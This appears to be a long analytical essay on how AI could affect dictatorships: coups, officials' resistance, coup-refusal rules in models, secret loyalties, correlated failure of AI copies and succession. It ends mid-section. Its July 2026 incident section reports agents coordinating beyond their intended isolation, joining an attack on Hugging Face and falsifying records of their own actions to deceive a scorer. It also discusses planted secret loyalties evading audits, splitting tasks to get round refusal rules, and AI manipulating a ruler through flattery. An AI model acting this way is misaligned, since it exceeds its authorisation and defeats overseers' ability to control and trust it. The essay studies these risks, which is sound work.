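This counts against the conclusion that AI makes supporters unnecessary, but AI could still make a ruler more secure. He would still depend on people, but they would lose their fortunes if he fell. Svolik describes a similar shift from "contested autocracy", in which allies can credibly threaten to remove the leader, to "established autocracy", in which they no longer can. McGovern argues that leaders bring about this shift by purging powerful allies and replacing them with people who have few resources of their own.

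An entrepreneur's dependence on the leader may not last. Ten years after the leader gives him his first contract, he may run the payment system, the police cameras and the ministry's software. He then has a power base, and the leader has a reason to break up his company. Older elites may object sooner. Kaire's wider research, on autocracies that opened their economies, found that leaders with strong elites often repressed opposition groups to reassure insiders who felt threatened by the change. A leader who promotes an AI elite might have to reassure his generals in the same way.

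### Officials who act before AI replaces them

A general who expects a robot to replace him has a reason to stage a coup while he still commands soldiers. McGovern argues that purges raise the risk of a coup in the short term but lower it for leaders who survive. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats timing as essential when a dictator splits up his security forces, because the army may retaliate.

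Suppose a ruler faces a 5 percent chance of a coup each year. If he replaces his officers, the risk rises to 15 percent for the three years this takes, then falls to 2 percent.

| | Chance of no coup in 10 years | Chance of no coup in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps his officers | 60% | 36% |
| He replaces them with AI | 53% | 44% |

With these invented figures, replacing the officers leaves a ruler better off only after about fourteen years. An elderly ruler might reasonably keep his officers, while a young one might take the risk of replacing them.

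A ruler could try to avoid the dangerous years by automating slowly. He could leave posts empty when officers retire, start with supply depots and present each step as a way to save money. Svolik's theory suggests that this could work, because allies who are unsure that a rebellion would succeed may tolerate a small power grab, and after several they may be too weak to resist. Svolik also argues that regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council help allies notice what the leader is doing. Party regimes may therefore resist this kind of automation better than personalist ones, if members understand what the software does.

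Officials can also resist without a coup. They can withhold data, exaggerate the system's mistakes or insist on approving every decision by hand. A few might learn to use the system for their own ends, as the Henan officials reportedly did.

### Models that refuse to help seize power

Developers can train AI systems to refuse some orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Forethought recommends that companies write rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids them to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate societal, military or economic control, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

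If every capable model followed such a rule reliably, the fourth premise of the argument would fail. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully fit it. A ruler could also train a domestic model without the rule, or remove the rule from a model whose weights he has. Breaking a plan into harmless-looking tasks might work too, since a request to draft a guard roster may not reveal why the guards are changing. Forethought says leaders could also use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to help. In tests by Tang and colleagues, some models gave way under long argument, which is some reason for concern, although the tests did not involve orders.

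Rules that bar AI models from helping anyone seize power may restrain a sitting dictator less than someone trying to become one. A sitting dictator mostly gives routine orders, such as paying the police or moving a regiment, which a model could carry out because they don't look like a seizure of power. A general's order to surround the palace is much easier to identify as part of a coup. A model that refused it would protect the ruler from his own army, so even a dictator might want his officers to use AI that refuses to help with coups.

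## AI systems as disloyal or mistaken subordinates

An AI system can work against a ruler even when nobody has asked it to help with a coup. It lacks an official's usual motives for betrayal, but it may still do something the ruler did not want, and he may be unable to tell whether it made a mistake or betrayed him.

### Four faults

Suppose an AI system distributes fuel to a ruler's army, and his most loyal regiment runs out while an ambitious general's depots are full.

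The system may have misunderstood an order. The ruler told it to cut waste, and it counted the regiment's reserve as waste.

An AI system may be pursuing an aim that its training produced by accident. For example, if its developers rewarded low fuel consumption, it may withhold fuel from whichever unit uses the most, even when its orders clearly forbid that.

An army's AI system may have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent master. For example, somebody may have trained it to favour a particular general before the army received it.

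Or an outsider may have captured it. The system worked as intended until someone with a stolen password began to give it orders.

| Fault | Who gains | What would end it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood order | Nobody in particular | A clearer order | Familiar from everyday use of AI |
| Accidental aim | Nobody in particular | Retraining | Observed in a developer's own tests |
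| Secret loyalty | Whoever planted it | Retraining, if it works, or a different model | Built by researchers in small models; conjecture for governments |
| Outside capture | The intruder | Shutting the intruder out | Observed for ordinary computer systems; conjecture for a ruler's AI adviser |

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call a model secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. A model that openly obeys one office has a singular loyalty, not a secret one. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

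It is hard to tell from an AI system's behaviour whether anyone intended it. Kwon and colleagues mention a widely used model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Someone may have intended this, or it may have been a side effect of training.

According to *AI Integrity* (2026), among those who might tamper with an AI system, insiders already have access but risk prosecution, while foreign states have almost unlimited budgets and risk mainly diplomatic trouble. A ruler can jail a disloyal engineer but has much less power over a foreign intelligence service.

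### What happened in July 2026

The best evidence on accidental aims comes from OpenAI's test of how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI intended the AI agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

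The agents were trying to get a passing score and looked for information about the program that would mark them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents expected the program to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

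Fortune (2026) suggested at the end of July that the models might not have regarded this as cheating, which would make it closer to a misunderstanding. METR's report, published four weeks later, gives evidence against this. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to be useful to the group, and because they tended to help other agents. METR's account is stronger because it draws on about 1,300 records of what agents did and reasoned, although METR relied heavily on AI tools to read them.

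Nobody ordered the attack, and neither report describes a planted loyalty. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common while it was training the main model, and that the training then reinforced them.

The incident also shows that an agent can come under someone else's direction without anyone stealing a password. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

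A ministry would probably face less risk than these events suggest. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a research prototype not intended for release, and it ran with reduced safeguards. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT service cut the tendency to break into infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. But a regime that wants unquestioning obedience might remove such safeguards because they also make a system refuse orders.

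In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such missed signs. OpenAI says they were missed because its procedures for passing warnings upwards were weak. In a centralised regime, staff would also have to worry about being punished for reporting that the ruler's favourite project is out of control.

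In late August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run while it tested how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It had also begun requiring monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they used tools in training or tests.

### Threats and rewards

Dictators mostly control subordinates through fear and favour. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that neither works on AI. He is a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, and his argument is conceptual. It runs roughly as follows:

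1. Authoritarian states depend on the threat of punishment and on virtues such as loyalty and sacrifice.
2. AI agents cannot suffer punishment, and any loyalty they show is only a simulation.
3. They can also move, change and multiply much faster than people.
4. A state that relies on them will therefore become less secure in the long run.

The second step is right about prison, since, as Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* remarks, nobody can send an AI to the gulag. But the July agents did respond to a penalty they expected, a failing score. At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed to falsify parts of it. The falsifications METR found were small trials, and agents that gave a reason for tampering wanted to deceive the scoring program rather than a person.

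Officials who fear an audit tend to hide their failures, and a ruler who trains his AI systems to avoid bad marks may teach them to do the same. Even without fear, this would recreate the dictator's dilemma, in which a ruler can't get honest information because his subordinates are afraid of him.

An AI system's loyalty is simulated, but this matters less than its lack of a personal stake in the ruler's survival. A ruler needs his guards to obey during a coup, whatever they feel, and he cannot know what a human general feels either. But a bodyguard who expects to die with the ruler has a reason to fight for him. Without that stake, an AI system's obedience depends entirely on its training and on who has access to it.

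The July incident gives some support to the third step. Agents got onto outside computers and used one of them as a base for further attacks. OpenAI was still able to stop the test runs and isolate the main model, so the agents had not permanently escaped its control. However, the alert that exposed the agents came eleven days after they returned to the internet on 8 July, and a coup can be over in one night.

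### Inspection, copying and retraining

Veitch also leaves out methods of control that no ruler could use on a vizier. Engineers can read an AI system's records, run the same copy through many trials and retrain it to change its behaviour.

Reading the records of AI agents' reasoning can work well. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of those records would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running at the time. This is the company's own estimate, made after it had learned what to look for. Sejanus, the Roman commander who nearly took over from the emperor Tiberius, left no such record of his reasoning.

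Inspection is also expensive. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits, and they could not question the main model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. A dictator could order a domestic company to provide all of this, but he would still need experts who understood it and were willing to tell him what they found.

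Secret loyalties are harder to find than open misbehaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to one politician in small models. Auditors who could only question the models did not find the loyalty unless they knew whom it served, and even then they seldom found it. Checking the training data did identify planted examples.

A ruler can list his likely rivals and have his staff test whether an AI system is loyal to any of them. These tests would miss a plotter he does not suspect. Searching the system's training data would be better, but a foreign supplier may refuse to hand it over.

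Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages, provided they stop anyone from secretly changing a model or its training data. That is reassuring for a developer who controls both, but a government that buys a finished model has to trust the developer.

Until recently, planting a secret loyalty in an AI model may not have been worth the effort. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that an attacker would have gained nothing valuable by planting one in Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2025. The incentive to plant one grows as models improve and governments use them for more tasks.

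Retraining can correct a fault in every copy at once, which is much faster than raising a new generation of officials. OpenAI says it now rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and trains them to distrust unauthorised instructions. But Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which hidden behaviour survived safety training. Retraining also gives whoever does it a chance to plant new hidden behaviour. Forethought describes a scenario, not yet observed, in which the head of an AI company tells his AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors.

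Replacing people with AI removes part of the agency problem, such as subordinates stealing fuel to sell. The rest shifts to the specialists who train, test and repair the AI.

### Harari's argument about Tiberius

An AI system that wanted power, or a person who secretly controlled one, could try to win over the ruler instead of fighting him. Yuval Noah Harari, who had argued in 2018 that AI might favour dictatorships, makes this case in his book *Nexus* (2024). Newwz Space's *The easiest way for an AI to seize power* quotes a passage in which he says an AI could gain power most easily by winning the favour of "some paranoid Tiberius".

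Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri in about AD 27 and left Rome largely to Sejanus, who commanded the imperial guard. Sejanus controlled much of what the emperor heard, and used this to destroy his own rivals by accusing them of treason.

In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that autocrats have always had most to fear from their own subordinates, who may overthrow them or turn them into puppets. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still meet resistance from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press, but in a dictatorship it would only have to manipulate "a single paranoid individual".

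Suppose an AI adviser can win over any one decision-maker half of the time. It would then control a one-man regime half of the time. In a democracy where five separate bodies all had to agree, it would succeed only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). But this assumes that the five bodies decide independently. If they all consult the same AI model, its chance of winning over all five could be much closer to half, and the democracy would lose much of its advantage.

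A paranoid ruler may also be difficult to win over. In a talk transcribed in archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari accepts that the people at the top would first have to trust the algorithm. Sycophancy could help a model gain that trust without any plan to do so, because a ruler may come to rely on an adviser who keeps telling him he is right. Suspicion can even make a ruler easier to steer. Sejanus could direct Tiberius's fears at other people without having to calm them.

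The weakest part of the argument, for now, is that an AI would seek political power for itself, since the July agents were trying to pass a test. A disloyal human subordinate, like Sejanus under Tiberius, is a more immediate danger. He could be an aide who decides which reports the AI adviser receives or an engineer who can edit its answers. He needs no exceptional technology, and the ruler may trust the AI adviser more than he would ever trust the aide.

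Tiberius eventually turned on Sejanus, who was dead by the end of AD 31. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia had warned him of the plot in a letter. If that is true, a second source of information saved him. A ruler who receives everything through one AI system would have no second source, even if the system were usually accurate.

### A hundred officials and a hundred copies

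Relying on one system also changes how failures are distributed. Suppose a ruler has 100 officials, each with an independent 1 percent chance of defecting in a given year. He could instead use 100 copies of one AI model that has a 1 percent chance of having a fault that makes every copy defect.

| | 100 independent officials | 100 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defectors | 1 | 1 |
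| Chance of at least one defector | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 defect | Practically zero | 1% |

The average number of traitors is the same in both cases. A ruler who relies on officials has to deal with a traitor in most years but almost never with ten at once, while one who relies on copies has no trouble in 99 years out of 100 and loses all of them on the same day in the other. He would learn very little about that danger from a long quiet period.

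This comparison understates the risk from human officials, because human plotters coordinate. If there is also a 0.5 percent chance each year of an organised plot involving twenty officials, ten or more officials would defect about once in 200 years, compared with once in 100 years for the copies, which makes the copies only about twice as dangerous.

The comparison may also overstate the risk from AI. Many errors are random, so a model that misreads one file in a hundred will not misread the same file in every office. Copies fail together only when there is a common cause, such as a planted loyalty or a bad update. Even then, copies in different situations may act differently.

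The July incident supports both points. Of 533 agents active in the group when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, but some refused. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the group. The agents had similar training and could persuade one another, and the figures do not show which mattered more.

### The price of several suppliers

Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that all the systems will fail at once. Suppose five companies each provide 20 of the 100 systems, and each company's model has its own 1 percent chance of a fault.

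| | At least 20 systems defect | At least 60 defect | All 100 defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Five suppliers | 4.9% | 0.001% | 1 in 10 billion |

Using five AI suppliers instead of one makes a ruler much safer if he can survive as long as most of his systems work. But if 20 armed machines are enough to take the palace, having five suppliers puts him in more danger, because a fault in any one of their models could bring him down. He would do better to use several suppliers across tax offices and ministries than in his personal guard.

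The low figures also depend on the faults being unrelated. Suppliers may train their models on much of the same text or buy the same components. Even a 1 in 500 chance of a fault common to all five would be about 200 times the 0.001 percent in the table. Different models can also influence each other if they can communicate. In July, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face, although a different model had gone first.

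Each extra supplier also learns some of the ruler's secrets, employs engineers he has to watch, and gives foreign spies another way in. When two systems give different answers about whether a general is loyal, somebody has to decide which answer to accept, and that person gains power over both systems.

Forethought recommends using several suppliers and ensuring that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. A dictator could readily impose the second rule on his generals, but if it also applied to him, somebody else could block him and his regime would no longer be centralised in the same way.

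## Succession, and AI as a ruler's heir or executor

A ruler whose officials, soldiers and AI systems all obey him will still die. If he names an heir, he gives that person a motive to remove him and some of the means to do it. If he names nobody, the elite may fight over his post when he dies, or remove him sooner because they fear that fight. The political scientist John Herz called the danger from a named heir the "crown prince problem" in 1952, and the economist Gordon Tullock also wrote about it in 1987.

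A ruler's natural death and his overthrow pose different risks to the regime. When he dies of old age, the post falls vacant without anyone having organised to seize it. In an overthrow, somebody has already gathered enough strength to take power and may also want to change the regime. A quarrel over the heir can follow a death or cause an overthrow.

### Why rulers and heirs fear each other

An heir who would have been content to wait may still turn on the ruler. *Last step to the throne* (Zhou, 2021) models a ruler whose health worsens each year and an heir who gradually gains power. Each year the heir decides whether to challenge the ruler, and the ruler decides whether to dismiss the heir. The heir is too weak to be a threat at first, and a dying ruler gains nothing by dismissing him. Conflict is most likely in the years between, when the heir is strong, the ruler is still healthy and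 each expects the other to strike.

An heir has good reason to fear dismissal. Zhou counts 27 crown princes in Chinese history since 221 BC who lost their titles, 21 of whom were killed by the ruler who dismissed them or by the next ruler.

A simplified version of the model shows when fear is enough to make an heir rebel. Let *S* be his chance of winning if he challenges the ruler now. If he is still the heir when the ruler dies, he takes over with probability *S* + *w* (at most 1), where *w* is the help he gets from law and custom. Let *x* be the chance that the ruler dismisses him first. He has a better chance of gaining power by striking now if

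*S* > (1 − *x*)(*S* + *w*).

With *S* = 0.5 and *w* = 0.3, the heir strikes if he thinks the chance of dismissal is above 37.5 percent. If law and custom are weak and *w* is 0.1, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. An impatient heir would strike at a lower chance of dismissal, since the formula does not include how much he would enjoy ruling in the meantime.

Naming an heir also provokes the people the ruler passes over. *The Strategic Logic of Authoritarian Leadership Succession* (Lee, 2026), an undergraduate honours thesis at the University of California, San Diego, models this with one ruler and two factions. In the model, the chance that a coup succeeds equals the plotters' share of power. If the ruler holds half of the power and each faction a quarter, a joint coup has a 50 percent chance of success. Naming one faction's leader as heir might shift a tenth of the total power from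 the ruler to him, which raises that chance to 60 percent. It also reduces the other faction's chance of taking over if it waits for the ruler to die, from 50 to 25 percent. That faction then has both a stronger motive to rebel and a better chance of success.

Lee argues that this is why so few autocrats name anyone. By the thesis's count, authoritarian regimes had a formal successor about 21 percent of the time between 1966 and 2023, and hereditary succession about 3 percent of the time. The count leaves out informal heirs, such as the son whom Kim Jong Il of North Korea prepared for power but did not name publicly until the year before his own death. A ruler may also name an heir because he expects the heir to be loyal. Jomo Kenyatta of Kenya and his successor, Daniel arap Moi, worked well together although they came from rival ethnic factions.

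Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled Turkmenistan until 2006, took great care to have no heir. He told his son to stay out of the country and purged his security chief, reportedly after a few colleagues had toasted the chief as a future leader. The constitution made the speaker of parliament next in line, but rivals ousted the speaker almost as soon as Niyazov died.

Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried the opposite course. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) recounts how he resigned as president in 2019 after 29 years, handed the post to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies. *After Putin* also mentions two rulers who fell after they seemed to be preparing a relative for power. Many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plans for his son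 Gamal caused the unrest in the Egyptian elite that preceded the 2011 revolution, and Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe when he appeared to be promoting his wife Grace.

### What happens when a ruler dies

Most regimes survive a ruler's natural death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They checked whether the regime was still in power one year and five years later, and compared these cases with rulers who left in other ways. The figures come from their own summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*

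| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact one year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year he left | 6% | 32% |

The right-hand column makes a ruler's death look safer for the regime than it is. According to Michigan State University's *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the other ways rulers leave power include coups, civil wars and foreign interventions, which often bring down the regime too.

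A fairer comparison is with later years in the same regimes. About ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year of the ruler's death, and about nine more fell over the next four years. The risk of collapse was therefore about four times as high in the first year (13 percent) as in each of the following four (roughly 3 percent). But such deaths are infrequent. These rulers had been in office for 16 years on average, so the extra ten percentage points of risk, spread over that time, come to about 0.6 points a year.

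Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the high survival rate to the interests of the people around the ruler. Those who stayed loyal to the end usually have privileges, which they can best protect by agreeing quickly on a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power should have gone to the chairman of the Senate under the constitution. The elite gave it to the prime minister instead, and the regime survived.

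These 79 regimes were probably more stable than most, since a fragile regime tends to fall before its ruler dies of old age. Rulers who left in other ways had served only seven years on average. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a new dictator died in his second year.

Highly personalised dictatorships collapsed after 22 percent of leaders' deaths, compared with 6 percent for dictatorships with a strong party or another institution to manage the succession. If the two groups together make up the 79 cases, these percentages mean about eight collapses against three, so a few different outcomes would change the ratio considerably. Recent protests or coups also made instability more likely. When a regime collapsed after a leader's death, another autocracy replaced it 70 percent of the time.

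Death in office is also the most common way that long-serving rulers leave power. *After Putin*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, covers 123 authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, excluding monarchies. Of the leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent lost power to protests and 10 percent to coups. Of those who were also personalist leaders aged 65 or over, half died in office.

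A ruler's natural death is less dangerous to the regime than many observers assume, even under personalist rule. The heir problem does more of its damage while the ruler is alive. If the army removes a president because he is promoting his wife, the data record an overthrow, not a failed succession. A ruler who keeps every able subordinate weak so that none can become an heir also governs worse every year, and counting deaths can't measure that decline.

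### Rules that make a handover easier

Some rules seem to ease the double bind. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng, 2021) used data on constitutions in African autocracies and found that regimes which formally made the vice president the successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. Meng argues that a vice president already controls money and staff, so other factions hesitate to challenge him. Naming somebody without a power base does not work, which fits the fate of Turkmenistan's speaker.

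Lee is more pessimistic because the same money and staff could help a vice president remove the ruler. The two arguments partly concern different outcomes, since a rule can make the handover peaceful and still shorten the ruler's time in office. However, Meng argues that constitutional rules also reduce the threat of coups. Elites who already respect written rules might also have managed a peaceful handover without this one.

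Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits automatically, so rivals have less to fight over. Lee draws on research by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell, who associate primogeniture with more stable rule in European monarchies. An eldest son is often a child when his father takes the throne, so he can wait to inherit. Lee doubts that family ties alone keep heirs loyal, because relatives whom a ruler passed over have often helped to oust him.

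A fixed order of succession can also backfire, because the ruler may face a powerful heir from his first day in power. A ruler who is free to choose can wait for an heir who poses no threat. With *w* at 0.3, an heir who already has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight would strike if he thought his chance of being dismissed was above 20 percent. The threshold for the weaker heir is 37.5 percent.

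### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

Foreign forces removed two rulers in early 2026. In both countries, somebody from the old elite soon held the vacant post.

On 3 January US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. The constitution gives the president's duties to the vice president in both temporary and permanent absences, according to Torres's *Who is Delcy Rodríguez, Venezuela’s leader after Maduro’s capture?* (2026). Within hours Vice President Delcy Rodríguez was chairing the National Defence Council. The Supreme Court ordered her to take over as president to guarantee "administrative continuity", according to a Reuters report quoted in Republic World's *Venezuela Vice President Delcy Rodriguez To Step In As 'Acting President'* (2026).

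The law gave less guidance on what should follow. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that her 180-day interim mandate was due to run out on 3 July, nine days after two earthquakes had killed more than 2,500 people, and that it was unclear what would come next. She and the generals were still among the main holders of power in October, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Politics Explained, Who Holds Power in 2026* (2026).

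Whether Venezuela's regime survived is debatable. Rodríguez had been a leading figure in the ruling movement for more than two decades, which suggests that only the leader changed. But Fermín (2026), in *A seis meses de la extracción*, counted more than 50 government appointments in her first six months and described her rule as *tutelado*, or under supervision. New leaders often bring in their own people, but if the United States can now block important policies, the group with influence over policy has changed. In that case, the regime may have ended by Geddes and colleagues' definition, even though its party stayed in office.

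US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. Officials quoted in Mint's *Mojtaba named Iran’s new Supreme Leader after wartime killing of Ali Khamenei?* said the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, pushed hard for Mojtaba.

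Iranians had neither seen nor heard their new leader since he took over, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) wrote in late August in *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war*. By then a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been leading decision-making in place of one man, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). Officials kept publishing written directives in his name. Article 111 of the constitution provides for a temporary council if a leader cannot do his job, but nobody had announced that the article was being used when Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* described the arrangement in November.

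Neither country's case belongs with the 79 natural deaths, and two cases are too few to settle much. But they suggest that an elite with a legal procedure can fill a post quickly even under attack. Iran's case also shows that it may remain unclear who actually governs after the post is filled.

### An AI system that keeps the administration running

Using AI to manage a succession is still conjecture, since the systems that governments run today mostly advise officials or handle routine services. Under the most modest proposal, these systems would keep paying salaries and pensions and renewing licences while the elite settles on a new ruler.

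An AI system with standing authority to continue existing payments would help most where the ruler personally approves everything. If every large payment needs his signature, those payments stop when he dies, and unpaid soldiers may listen to a plotter. But Venezuela's court filled the gap in authority within about a day by naming Rodríguez, and most of the 79 regimes survived the year after their ruler's death without AI. Even if an AI system had removed all the extra danger in that year, only about eight more of them would have survived it.

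Orders issued in a ruler's name after his death are harder to handle than those he gave while alive. His account probably carries the highest authority in a centralised regime, and anyone who has the password can still use it after he dies. Engineers could guard against this with a caretaker mode. Once a recognised body confirmed the death, the system would continue existing payments and services but block new appointments, troop movements and unusually large payments until a successor took office.

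Such a mode would suit a pension office better than an army. A regiment that moves to the capital may be protecting the handover or starting a coup, and software that blocks the move could help either side. The mode would also need a time limit, because otherwise the factions could put off an agreement for years while the people who maintain the system governed in practice. With a deadline, though, a faction that expects to lose knows exactly how long it has left to act. A deadline can also pass without producing a successor, as Venezuela's 180 days showed.

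The same technology could help courtiers hide a ruler's death. A language model trained on his letters could write convincing directives for months, which might keep rivals quiet long enough for the inner circle to agree. Afterwards, nobody would know which of his last orders were genuine. The existence of such tools can itself cause doubt. In November 2026 Iranian media released a video of the meeting that chose Mojtaba Khamenei. *Iran's new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again* (Azarmehr, 2026), a commentary hostile to the regime, asked whether AI had generated the video, because three of the clerics hardly seemed to move. The commentary offers no proof, but even a government whose leader really was healthy would now find it harder to convince people of that by video.

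### An AI system that enforces the choice of heir

A more ambitious ruler might use AI to enforce his choice of heir. He would store a name in the system, keep it secret and change it whenever he liked. On his death the system would announce the name and give that person control of every automated part of the state.

In principle, this avoids both halves of the double bind. An heir who does not know he has been chosen gains no power from the choice and has no new reason to remove the ruler early. The elite know that a successor has been chosen, so they have less to fear from the ruler's death.

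The main difficulty is that a secret heir has had no chance to build support. Zhou notes that Hafez al-Assad of Syria spent six years building support for his son Bashar, and Meng's findings suggest that an heir without resources of his own will struggle. The system can hand over only what it controls, which in 2026 would be files, payments and some services. People still command the regiments, and a general who dislikes the named heir could ignore the choice, as Uzbekistan's elite ignored the rule about the Senate chairman. If some future system controlled most of the police and army, even an unknown heir could take over, but so could anyone who altered the stored name.

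Keeping the heir's name secret creates its own problems. Engineers might find out the name and sell it. The ruler could also hint separately to three ministers that each is the heir, which would keep all three loyal while he lived but leave two feeling cheated when he died.

If the ruler instead announces the heir's name, enforcement by AI has the same effect as a larger *w*. The heir in the earlier example has even odds in a fight. If the system raises *w* from 0.3 to 0.5, he is certain to take over once the ruler dies, and he strikes only if he thinks the chance of dismissal is above 50 percent. This makes both men safer, but the heir still has to worry about dismissal because the ruler can change the name.

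The ruler could remove that worry by giving up the power to change his named heir, but he would then be stuck with an heir who might prove cruel or incompetent. The heir would also receive the whole state as soon as the ruler died, whatever the cause, so he could gain power by poisoning the ruler, which takes far less power than defeating his army. Many legal systems bar killers from inheriting from their victims. A succession system could copy this rule, but somebody would have to decide how the ruler had died. A rival could also poison the ruler and blame the heir.

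The system also needs a way to detect that the ruler has died or lost power. He could confirm every week that he is alive and in charge. If illness or a technical fault makes him miss one week in a thousand, the system has about a 65 percent chance of handing his state to the heir by mistake within twenty years. Waiting for four missed weeks in a row would make a mistake very unlikely, but the country might then spend a month without a ruler. Capture is harder to detect, because the ruler is still alive and his captors may be able to force him to confirm anything. Venezuela and Iran leave such judgements to people, who can look at the circumstances.

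Even without AI, a signed and dated record of the ruler's choice, with copies in several places, would make his last wishes hard to forge, but it would not oblige anyone to respect them.

### An AI system that applies a dead ruler's wishes

Some rulers may want something that simply carries out their wishes instead of a human heir. An AI system seems to suit this role because, unlike a crown prince, it would have no career to advance by removing the ruler early. Problems would arise later, when it had to deal with events the ruler did not foresee.

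Imagine that the founder of an island state dies after thirty years in power. He has left three instructions in an AI system that must approve all government spending: never sell the port to foreigners, keep bread cheap, and never let the army choose the government. Two years later an earthquake wrecks the port. The only company able to rebuild it is foreign and wants a forty-year lease in return, and the founder never mentioned leases. Without a port the island cannot import enough wheat, and the price of bread will triple.

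#### Who interprets the instructions

The instructions, read literally, allow the lease. But the founder may have wanted to keep foreigners from controlling the port, and a forty-year lease would defeat that purpose. He also wanted bread to be cheap, which is a reason to grant the lease, and he did not say which instruction should take priority.

The system could try to predict what the dead ruler would have decided. While he was alive, his staff could have tested this by hiding a hundred of his past decisions from the system and counting how many it guessed correctly. But guessing 90 ordinary decisions correctly is weak evidence that it could predict his response to a disaster he never faced. He might also have changed his mind after seeing the ruined port, as living rulers do.

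Whoever asks the question can influence the answer. A minister who wants the lease could ask the system whether the founder would have let children go hungry, and a general who opposes it could ask whether the founder would have given his port to foreigners. A model that tends to agree with its users may give both the minister and the general the answers they want, and each could then claim the founder's support.

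People also interpret dead rulers loosely without AI. Geo News' *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader?* reports that a member of the Assembly of Experts said the choice of the new leader followed Ali Khamenei's guidance that Iran's leader should be "hated by the enemy". As evidence, he noted that the United States had mentioned the candidate by name. President Trump had called Mojtaba Khamenei unacceptable. Several other candidates could probably have passed this test, so the guidance did little to narrow the choice. It also gave the enemy some influence, since a foreign president who understood the rule could have helped one candidate by condemning him or harmed another by praising him.

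#### Who may amend them

If nobody can change the founder's instructions, one of them will eventually do serious harm. If the chance of an event that makes an instruction ruinous is 3 percent a year, the chance of at least one such event is 46 percent over twenty years and 78 percent over fifty. The islanders would then have to break the system or live with the damage.

If the next president can change the founder's instructions, they are only advice. He may follow them for a while because the founder is popular, but he still holds power. North Korea's 1998 constitution named Kim Il-sung eternal president four years after his death, while his son made the decisions.

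The founder could instead require several people to agree to any change. This makes hasty changes less likely, but it also creates a body that can block the president, so the island's regime would no longer be centralised in the way it was under the founder.

#### Who holds the access keys

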